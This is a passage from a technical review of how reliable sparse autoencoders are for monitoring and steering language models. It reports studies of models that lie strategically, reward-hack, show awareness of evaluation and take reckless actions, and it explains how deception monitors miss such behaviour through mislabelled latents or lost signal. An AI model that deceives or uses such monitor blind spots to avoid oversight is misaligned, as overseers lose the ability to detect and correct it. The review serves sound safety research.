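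Some scores were well below 0.5. When the model denied hazardous knowledge, logistic regression on its responses scored 0.35 with activations and 0.31 with SAE codes, which means both probes tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. If deception were one concept with one direction, a good probe for it shouldn't reverse. But the training examples differed from the tests in style and subject, so the model may have a general deception direction that the probes missed.

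The similar results for the two inputs also call for some caution. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, and their SAE probes could use the whole code, not just a few latents. The probes trained on each kind of lie may also have learned clues specific to that test set. The results make it unlikely that this SAE discarded much of the available signal, but they don't show how many latents carry it. They also may not hold for other models. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes.

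### Silent latents and wrong labels

In most proposals for SAE monitors, someone searches the latents' labels for a word like "deception" and watches the matching latents, rather than training a probe. This adds another way to fail, because the labels can point to the wrong latents even when the code contains the information.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested deception-related latents using a game in which a model secretly leads one faction and can improve its chances of winning by lying about its role. All 38 models in the study lied at least once. During lies, Gemma Scope latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most cases. Only one of the expected latents, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably.

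A latent for stories of betrayal could be correctly labeled and still be unrelated to a model's own lies. A wrong label can also hide a useful latent. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for Italy would have missed it.

Researchers can check whether the labels or the codes are at fault by ignoring the labels and training a probe on all the latents. DeLeeuw and colleagues took a step toward this with a different task, in which a simulated stock trader receives inside information. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts and compared the average latents for responses that made the trade with those for refusals. The two groups were mostly separate in plots of the unlabelled codes, in SAEs for both an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter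 model.

This shows that the codes differed between the groups, but not that they revealed deception. The groups differed in whether the model traded, and a model can trade on inside information without lying about it. The most distinctive latents in the smaller model concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These could reflect the wording of the prompt or the form of the response. The study also didn't train dense or all-latent probes on lies from the game, so the "deception" latents could have failed to activate because of the labels, the sparse code or the lack of a general deception concept. Some models played only a few games, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

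### Where SAE monitors have done well

The strongest practical case comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a detector for personal information such as names, addresses and phone numbers in messages to an AI agent, and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, deployed the detector. Goodfire reports the results itself and has a commercial interest in them.

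The detector runs a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main one and uses an SAE with 32,768 latents to classify each token. For privacy reasons, training used only synthetic messages in English and Japanese. On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal information than probes on activations did, and its performance dropped less between synthetic and real data. But a smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task did as well at finding the exact text and better at finding at least half of each item. The report's most striking comparison, an F1 score of 96% against 51%, is between the SAE probe and the same Llama model prompted to do the task, not between the SAE probe and a probe on activations.

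Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger, and the task involved individual tokens instead of whole prompts. The SAE was also relatively small for its model, which should reduce feature splitting. The language of the text may also matter, because SAE probes had no advantage on English text alone.

The type of classifier could also contribute. The best SAE probe was a random forest, and the best ordinary probe on single activations used XGBoost. Both build decision trees that test one input at a time. Individual latents are often meaningful, but individual coordinates of an activation usually aren't, so decision trees may benefit more from an SAE than linear probes do. This can't be the full explanation, since Goodfire also tried logistic regression on activations and got worse results than with XGBoost.

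Bricken and colleagues had found a similar advantage in their bioweapons study. When they translated test prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in base64, a classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one on activations. This is the opposite of what happened with the "living room" latent. But they had trained their SAE on data with a large share of biology text, and the classifier could combine many latents, so the result doesn't show that single latents work across languages.

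Their classifiers did best on synthetic data when they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair because the ordinary classifier also took the highest value of each activation coordinate, and those coordinates have no particular meaning. In their own tests on 60 datasets, taking the highest value of each latent raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a better baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, so much of the SAE's apparent benefit had come from using the whole prompt.

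### Finding problems nobody was looking for

A dense probe learns any flaw in its labelled examples. SAEs have been more useful for finding such flaws. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Every harmful prompt in their data was an instruction, so any question was harmless. They corrected this before the final comparison, which also improved the dense probe's training data. The published scores therefore don't reflect one of the SAE's main contributions.

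Bricken and colleagues found that their classifier treated a latent for academic formatting instructions as evidence of harmlessness. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for punctuation distinguished human from AI writing with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts in the dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human texts did.

Dense probes can reveal some of the same problems. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probe for AI writing on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Subhash and Josh still found the SAE easier to use, because public tools already provide examples and descriptions for each latent. They also expect the dense-probe method to miss a flaw that is only the second or third strongest influence on a probe, whereas a list of latents can show several influences separately.

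These discoveries require less of an SAE than monitoring does. A latent that reveals something unexpected is useful even if the dictionary misses many other surprises, but a monitor has to fire on nearly every case of a concept chosen in advance, including cases unlike those in its training data.

### What developers used in 2026

Anthropic used both sparse codes and probes to examine Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it published the model's system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. The card includes tests for whether the model is aware of being evaluated but doesn't say so. Anthropic also used "emotion probes" to assess the model's welfare.

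According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic also selected SAE latents for deception, distress, awareness of evaluation and reward hacking (getting a high training score without doing the task as intended). An automated system regularly checked samples of the model's training transcripts for these latents. *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the summary, places the SAE about two thirds of the way through the model and lists latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers used gradients to find the latents that mattered to the model's behaviour. Gradients estimate how a small change in each latent would affect the output.

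Anthropic kept using internal evidence in its assessments later in the year. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, it reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware of transgressing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a more systematic measure from the Claude Mythos 5.2 card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the evidence linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model. Scores were in that range for 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5.

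The term "interpretability tools" could cover SAE latents, probes or both. A score of 1 means that the state is "absent from the readouts". If those readouts come from latents, a transcript could score 1 because the model wasn't aware of the test, or because its awareness was in the error term or in a latent with a different label. Differences between two models' scores could also partly reflect how well the tools work on each model. To check for this, researchers would need transcripts in which they know from other evidence that the model was aware, so they could count how often the readouts failed to show it.

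## How distorted latents change the effect of steering

Monitoring depends on the encoder and steering mostly on the dictionary, so an SAE can work for one and not the other. For example, a "deception" latent might stay at zero while a model lies, but adding its direction to the activation could still change how truthful the model is.

### Adding a direction or substituting a reconstruction

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple $\alpha$ of latent $i$'s direction to the original activation:

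$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_i .$$

The alternative is to edit the code. Researchers run the encoder, change latent $i$ from $z_i$ to a chosen value $c$, and give the model the decoded result in place of the activation. The unedited reconstruction is $x - e$, so the model receives

$$x' = x - e + (c - z_i)\,d_i .$$

Substitution discards the error term even if $c = z_i$, when the edit itself changes nothing. The error term may have a larger norm than the edit, and discarding it removes any concept that the dictionary failed to capture. If a trace of harmful intent exists only in the error term, the model may then treat a dangerous request as harmless, even though nobody edited a latent about harm.

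Adding $e$ back solves this problem by leaving only the shift along $d_i$, although that shift is still the wrong size if $z_i$ is inaccurate. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) and *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) both add $e$ back.

### Editing absorbed and split latents

In the absorption toy, a child latent that has absorbed its parent has the direction $(w_p + w_c)/\sqrt2$. Raising it by $\alpha$ gives

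$$x' = x + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt2}\,w_p + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt2}\,w_c ,$$

so the general concept rises as much as the specific one. Suppose a "task finished" latent has absorbed part of a deception direction. A developer who raises it to make an agent complete more of its work would also push the agent towards deception. Real latents may mix concepts less evenly. The "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for S, so raising it by 10 adds about 1.2 along that direction, compared with 7.1 in the toy.

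The table shows how much of each concept the activation contains after different edits, with the error term kept. Parent and child both have strength 1 when present.

| Edit | Parent only | Parent and child | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | parent 1 | parent 1, child 1 | 0 |
| Set parent latent to 0 | 0 | parent 1, child 1 | 0 |
| Set child latent to 0 | parent 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set parent latent to 2 | parent 2 | parent 3, child 1 | parent 2 |
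| Subtract the parent's direction once | 0 | child 1 | parent −1 |

Switching off the parent latent has no effect on inputs where the child is present, because the latent is already zero there. Setting the latent to 2 overshoots on those inputs, because the edit adds the full amount to an activation that already contains the parent concept.

Subtracting the parent's direction works on every input that contains the parent, because absorption damages the parent's encoder row but not its dictionary direction, and plain subtraction never uses the encoder. However, it also gives inputs without the parent a negative amount of it, which may never have occurred in training.

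A split concept causes a similar failure. Suppose eight latents each cover one kind of deception, with directions $(g + u_i)/\sqrt2$, where $g$ is common to all kinds and $u_i$ is specific to one. Setting the "flattery" latent to zero leaves the other seven kinds unchanged. Raising it adds as much of what is peculiar to flattery as of deception in general. Adding several of the latents together gives a cleaner push, because the shared parts add up and the specific parts point in different directions. The cosine similarity between $g$ and the sum of $n$ such latents is

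$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}},$$

which is 0.71 for one latent, 0.82 for two and 0.94 for eight.

The usual methods rank latents by how differently they fire on desired and undesired text, then steer with the top $k$. To recover split concepts, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, kept some of the top latents and filled the remaining places with latents that have similar directions. They tested this with four ranking methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, covering sentiment, toxicity and conflicts between sources of knowledge. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, but by only 1.4 percentage points on average and 4.5 at most. The gains are consistent with splitting, but they could also come from choosing better latents for some other reason. They may be small because methods that already combine many latents include most of the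 pieces of a split concept.

### Why a steering vector may not decompose into latents

Many steering vectors come from labelled examples instead of an SAE. Like the refusal direction, such a vector is the difference between two average activations, $v = \bar x_{+} - \bar x_{-}$, for prompts that do and do not show some behaviour. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that running $v$ through an SAE to see which concepts it contains can give an almost meaningless result. They used 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, with Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope SAE.

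One reason is that an SAE learns to encode activations, and a difference between activations is a different kind of input. Subtracting two activations cancels whatever they have in common, but the encoder still adds its full bias. Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, so the bias dominates. When Mayne and colleagues encoded a vector of zeros, they got nearly the same code as for the corrigibility vector:

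| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Lengthening the vector $v$ doesn't help. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along latent 4888's direction regardless of the text's topic, and the latent's bias of 86.20 offsets it. The subtraction removes that component, and no multiple of $v$ restores it.

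The other reason is that a vector computed as a difference needs negative coefficients. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the non-corrigible ones, so the vector should contain negative amounts of them. A standard SAE can return only zero or positive values. It may also turn a negative amount of one latent into a positive amount of another. For example, latent 14004 fired on non-corrigible prompts, and its direction is nearly opposite to that of latent 3517, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. The SAE therefore gave latent 3517 a positive value, although that latent rarely fired on either kind of prompt.

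Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the two sets of activations separately and subtracting the codes afterwards, as Kissane and colleagues did for the refusal direction. Adding the difference between the average error terms makes the sum exact:

$$v = \sum_i (\bar z_{i,+} - \bar z_{i,-})\,d_i + (\bar e_{+} - \bar e_{-}).$$

The inputs are now ordinary activations, and the coefficients can be negative. The last term is still outside the dictionary, so a list of latents can omit much of what makes the vector work.

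Later methods address both points. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a baseline that builds a steering vector from the largest positive and largest negative differences between average codes. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a small SAE on steering vectors, so they are its normal input. This SAE has no decoder bias and its coefficients are still non-negative, so it needs two directions for a concept that some vectors increase and others decrease.

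### How well SAE steering works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of steering methods. The researchers drew 500 concepts for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. They used each method to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

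| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues steered by plain addition, so discarded error terms can't explain the low SAE score. Most of the shortfall isn't specific to SAEs. A difference in means also scored far below prompting, and a linear probe's direction did worse than an SAE latent. ReFT-r1 shows that a single direction can steer much better when it is trained for steering.

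Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the average AUROC for detecting concepts from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. The best latent for detecting a concept may not have the best direction for producing it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels account for some of the SAE result.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov responded by choosing latents according to their effects. They gave each latent an output score, which measures whether increasing its activation makes the model more likely to produce the tokens that its direction should favour. Dropping latents with low scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective and competitive with supervised methods. The score suits concepts that have characteristic words, but it is less clear which tokens a general deception latent should favour.

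Even latents that affect the output can be hard to steer with. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discarded latents with almost no effect on the output, then steered with the rest at increasing strength until the model's behaviour changed. In a 9-billion-parameter model, the greatest strength tested was too weak for 2.7% of the latents at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36. A failure to steer may therefore be due more to the choice of layer than to a defect in the latent.

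Jørgensen and Hansen obtained much better AxBench scores with Gemma 2 9B. They labelled latents by matching their activations to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball" or "alcohol". They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each latent. On several forums, steering came close to the LoRA score from the original benchmark, though prompting remained better. Screening latents by output score added little, so the improved labels probably mattered more.

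Jørgensen and Hansen's result supports the dictionary less than it appears to. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts were easier. They also selected the concepts that latents matched best, whereas a safety team has to start from a concept it needs and may find no good latent for it. The same procedure didn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

Steering with several latents can work better than steering with one. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, SAE methods that combined many latents beat a difference in means in every comparison except knowledge conflicts on Gemma. On Llama 2, the largest gap was on sentiment, where the SAE methods had a success rate of 66% and the difference in means had 45%. AxBench tested a single latent for each concept, so its ranking doesn't apply to these methods.

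### Missed medical hazards and false answers

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical test in which SAE steering had no effect. Qwen 2.5 7B read 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that required action. It caught 65 hazards and missed 79, although a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers took the 20 latents most associated with hazards and set them to their average values on the cases the model had caught, and then to twice those values. Neither setting corrected any of the 79 misses or made any of the 65 correct answers wrong.

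However, the SAE was poor. Basu and colleagues trained it on only 62,662 tokens, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 latents were active on each token. They found 3,695 latents associated with hazards, so the 20 they set may have carried very little of the signal. Setting 20 random latents also changed nothing, so the experiment doesn't show whether any edit through this SAE was large enough to affect an answer.

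A steering vector built from the difference between caught and missed cases did better. At the greatest strength, it corrected 19 misses and spoiled 4 correct answers. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and spoiled 5, while a random direction corrected 7 and spoiled 7. The comparison doesn't show whether the SAE's dictionary caused the difference, because the researchers applied the vector at layer 23 and edited the SAE at layer 14. The count of misses is also uncertain because it relied on keywords, and a broader set of phrases reduced it from 79 to 39.

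Steering with latents labelled as deception gave a more encouraging result in Llama 3.3 70B. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) is mainly about when models claim to be conscious, but it also tests the latents on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each trial added positive or negative multiples of two to four latents related to deception and roleplay. The average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and suppression gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 question categories that could be compared.

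These numbers show that the latents' directions affect truthfulness, but not that suppression made the model more truthful than usual, because Berg and colleagues report no score for the unsteered model on this test. If that model would also score 0.44, amplification caused the whole difference. They also report no TruthfulQA results for unrelated latents, so they can't rule out that amplifying many other latents would lower the score too. Amplifying a roleplay latent could also produce false answers by making the model speak as a character.

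### Harm from the dictionary and harm from the push

Suppose a latent's direction is $\cos\theta\,w + \sin\theta\,u$, where $w$ is the intended concept and $u$ is everything else, perpendicular to it. Adding an amount $a$ of the concept requires $\alpha = a/\cos\theta$, which also adds

$$a\tan\theta$$

of $u$. With a cosine of 0.95, the unwanted part is a third as large as the intended one. With the 0.71 of an evenly mixed latent, they are equal. Switching off a latent can do another kind of damage if it was cancelling part of a second latent's direction.

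A perfect dictionary would avoid both problems, but a strong push along $w$ alone could still move the activation far outside its normal range. To separate the harm caused by distorted latents from the harm caused by a strong push, researchers need to compare SAE steering with another method that changes the behaviour by the same amount. Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much damage comes from the size of the push alone.

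In AxBench, stronger steering made the models follow instructions less well, whether the direction came from an SAE or from labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen describe even successful steering as "controlled damage". When they raised a latent for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the side effects of strengthening refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They raised one refusal-related latent at layer 6 and kept the SAE's error term, so none of the harm came from discarding what the SAE failed to reconstruct. They compared the results with a cautious system prompt and with attention steering, which makes the model attend more to that prompt and uses no SAE. The benchmarks included MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and GSM8K, which tests school mathematics.

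| Method | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Latent set to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent set to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. With attention steering, the model refused almost the same share of unsafe requests as with the latent set to 10, and its scores on both benchmarks fell by almost the same amount. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that latents for refusal may be entangled with general abilities, but at this refusal rate the damage isn't specific to the SAE. Raising the latent from 10 to 12 increased the refusal rate for unsafe requests by another five percentage points and halved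 the GSM8K score. No other method in the table reaches that refusal rate, so the larger loss can't be compared.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, from declining to help with crimes to saying that a question lacks information. The directions for different kinds often had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusals. Directions averaged from SAE latents gave essentially the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones as directions computed from activations. Excess refusals therefore seem to result from steering itself, whether or not the direction comes from an SAE.

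The most direct evidence of harm from a poor dictionary comes from image models. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used SAE latents to improve the classifications of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With an SAE trained on the images in question, steering improved accuracy on all six datasets. With a general-purpose SAE, steering substantially reduced accuracy on some datasets, including one of aircraft, where the SAE reconstructed the activations badly. The researchers therefore skip steering on images with a high FVU. This check can detect missing concepts, but it can't detect absorption because absorption leaves the reconstruction accurate.

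## How to test whether a dictionary kept a given concept

A high reconstruction error is a sign that an SAE has dropped something, but it doesn't identify which concept. Other general scores have the same weakness because they average over tokens, latents or a fixed set of test concepts. In an extreme case that Delisle and Tan found in Qwen, an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but lost a third of the variance outside one direction.

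General scores can also be high when there is little to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on networks with random weights often score about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs trained on real language models. A random network's activations still carry information about the input token, so a latent can fire on one word and be easy to describe. But the network has learned nothing about refusal or deception, so a good score can't show that an SAE has found such concepts.

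### Recovering concepts from artificial data

If researchers build activations from known concepts, they can check directly whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues did this with 3,200 concepts. When all the concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, which would look respectable on a real model. But only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent in the BatchTopK SAE. The TopK SAE recovered nearly all the concepts. They think this is because TopK limits the number of active latents on every input, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

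When frequencies were unequal, TopK recovered roughly five times as many concepts as the other three types of autoencoder, although all four explained about the same share of the variance. Even TopK's near-perfect result measures only how closely decoder directions match the concepts. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that cosine similarity between these directions doesn't show whether a latent ever fires, because that depends on the encoder.

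Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a benchmark with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, many of them in family trees where a child occurs only with its parent. Matryoshka SAEs did best among the SAEs, detecting their matched concepts with an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common concepts averaged an F1 of 0.974. Every concept in these data has a fixed direction, so the gap can't be due to concepts lacking one. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, which makes them more likely to mix concepts, but SAEs for language models probably have too few as well. Nobody knows how much hierarchy or correlation a language model contains, so these scores don't predict how many of its concepts an SAE would recover.

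Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on this benchmark, and Matryoshka came last of the four types. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine similarity between a concept and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. The two papers measured recovery differently and may have trained their SAEs differently, so neither ranking is a reliable basis for choosing a type.

### Random dictionaries on real models

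Nobody knows the true concepts in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs with random parts would score much worse than ordinary ones. They built three baselines:

- a *frozen decoder*, whose directions stay at random values while the encoder learns
- a *soft-frozen decoder*, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points
- a *frozen encoder*, whose rows stay random while the thresholds and decoder learn

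The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The causal editing test, RAVEL, replaces some of a city's latents with another city's. It checks whether the model then changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but not others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
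|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.641 |

Automatic explanations also worked almost as well for the soft-frozen SAE, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 0.90 for the trained one. But no single baseline does well on every test, and five-latent probes do clearly better on the trained SAE, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons across two models, at one-latent probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20, with only three runs of each.

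The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is essentially no chance of any latent being able to reach a particular concept's exact direction. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

with a concept perpendicular to that starting point. The "starts with S" latent in Gemma Scope had about the same cosine similarity with its probe. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal about a concept.

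Some results on causal editing are close because of how the test is scored. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the fully trained one scored 0.527. A small gap on that layer is therefore weak evidence of either dictionary's quality.

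The baselines show that a good score on these tests doesn't establish that an SAE learned a model's concepts. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with any common label by chance. But the baselines don't show that trained SAEs learned nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each test.

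### What SAEBench adds

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench because no single score was adequate. It has eight measures:

| Property | Measures |
|---|---|
| Detecting concepts | Probes on a few latents; absorption |
| Interpretability | How well a written description predicts when a latent fires |
| Reconstruction | How much of the model's next-token performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
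| Separating concepts | RAVEL; unlearning biology knowledge; removing a false association from a classifier (SCR); damaging one concept's probe but not others (TPP) |

SAEBench tested more than 200 SAEs of seven types on a range of measures. A better balance of sparsity and reconstruction didn't reliably improve the other measures. When fewer than 100 latents were active per token on average, BatchTopK SAEs had the best reconstruction, but Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and separated concepts better. Wider dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability scores, but they also had more absorption, and most types got worse at spurious correlation removal. Someone who chose the widest SAE for its reconstruction could therefore end up with a less reliable latent for the concept they wanted to monitor.

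Some of the measures are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of them, including a newer probing test with 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. If a test's scores have standard deviation $s$, two single scores must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. The required difference is 0.008 for five-latent probes on the 113 datasets, but 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents, which is almost as large as the average TPP score of 0.094. For one-latent probes on the original five datasets it is 0.035, which is more than the gap of 0.029 between the trained and frozen-decoder SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' results. Their results are averages over three runs and so less noisy than single scores, but the comparison suggests that this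 test is poor at detecting small differences.

SCR and TPP can score worse SAEs above better ones, which is a more serious problem than noise. With 500 latents removed, scores on both metrics fell as training went on. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for the artificial benchmark, with the true directions and amounts of the 4,096 most common concepts. On SCR at its standard setting, this SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

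Probing accuracy tracked true recovery best, but it stopped distinguishing between SAEs while they were still far from perfect. Probes on 16 latents detected single concepts with over 99% accuracy in almost every trained SAE, although the average cosine similarity between latents and their matched concepts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A successful probe on several latents is therefore good evidence that the code kept a concept, but weak evidence that any single latent has the right direction for steering.

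### What a faithfulness certificate bounds

A benchmark score describes a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a guarantee about the whole distribution that the sample came from. They replace the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions and run the rest of the model as usual. If $R(M)$ is the original model's average loss in bits per token, then

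$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta .$$

Here $R(h)$ is the loss with reconstructions that use only latents seen in an earlier calibration sample, and $\epsilon$ is the average absolute change in loss when the full reconstruction replaces the activation. The variable $\eta$ is the share of inputs that need a latent missing from the calibration sample, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses.

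All three terms are measured on new text, with an added margin for sampling error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ sequences. The guarantee requires the model, the SAE and the set of latents to stay fixed, and the sequences to be independent draws from the same distribution. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also mix the model's predictions equally with a uniform guess over the vocabulary, because otherwise the loss would have no upper limit.

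A certificate counts as informative if its bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B. With 10,000 sequences, the bound at layer 30 was 7.9 bits. No amount of text produced an informative certificate at layers 4, 8, 12 or 16. This may be partly because the method kept only the 64 largest latents per input, even for SAEs designed to select latents by a different rule. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2.

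The certificate sets a low standard. If an SAE raises the loss by $g$ bits, the first two terms add up to about $R(M) + 2g$. Llama's own loss was 5.29 bits, so with enough text and no missing latents, the certificate remains informative until $g$ reaches 5.8 bits, more than doubling the loss. Layer 20 passed even though the model's top prediction with the reconstruction matched its original one only 36% of the time. Layer 16, where the match was 18%, would also have passed if no latents had been missing from the calibration sample.

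Like variance explained, a certificate can't rule out the loss of a rare concept, because losing one that affects one token in 100,000 raises the average by at most about 0.00017 bits. The guarantee also covers only the kind of text sampled, here English web text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that it doesn't address the meaning or causal role of individual latents.

Certificates for individual latents would be more useful, but none yet works on real dictionaries. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) issued 43,838 certificates on synthetic data without an error, but couldn't certify any latent in a trained dictionary. Mendoza-Smith likewise found that none of the trained models studied met the conditions that guarantee recovery of sparse codes. Those conditions are sufficient, so when a model doesn't meet them, the theorem doesn't establish whether recovery succeeds or fails.

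### A worked test for harmful intent

To find out whether an SAE kept the concept of harmful intent, a team has to measure that concept directly.

The team collects 400 harmful requests for testing: 100 threats, 100 about fraud, 100 about weapons and 100 disguised as fiction. It adds 400 harmless requests on the same subjects and in the same styles, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting talk of weapons alone. The team trains a linear probe on activations from separate examples and scales its weights $b$ to length 1. For each kind of request, it then measures the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations along $b$, and repeats the measurement on the reconstructions.

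The team also trains one probe on the reconstructions and another on the error terms. It sets the thresholds for every probe and for the latent labelled "harmful request" so that each wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. The last four columns show recall.

| Kind of request | Difference in activation | Difference in reconstruction | Share kept | Activation probe | Reconstruction probe | Error-term probe | "Harmful request" latent |
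|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 2.0 | 1.9 | 95% | 97% | 96% | 40% | 92% |
| Fraud | 2.0 | 1.9 | 95% | 96% | 95% | 38% | 8% |
| Weapons | 2.0 | 1.9 | 95% | 96% | 93% | 42% | 20% |
| Disguised as fiction | 2.0 | 0.3 | 15% | 95% | 12% | 88% | 4% |
| All | 2.0 | 1.5 | 75% | 96% | 74% | 52% | 31% |

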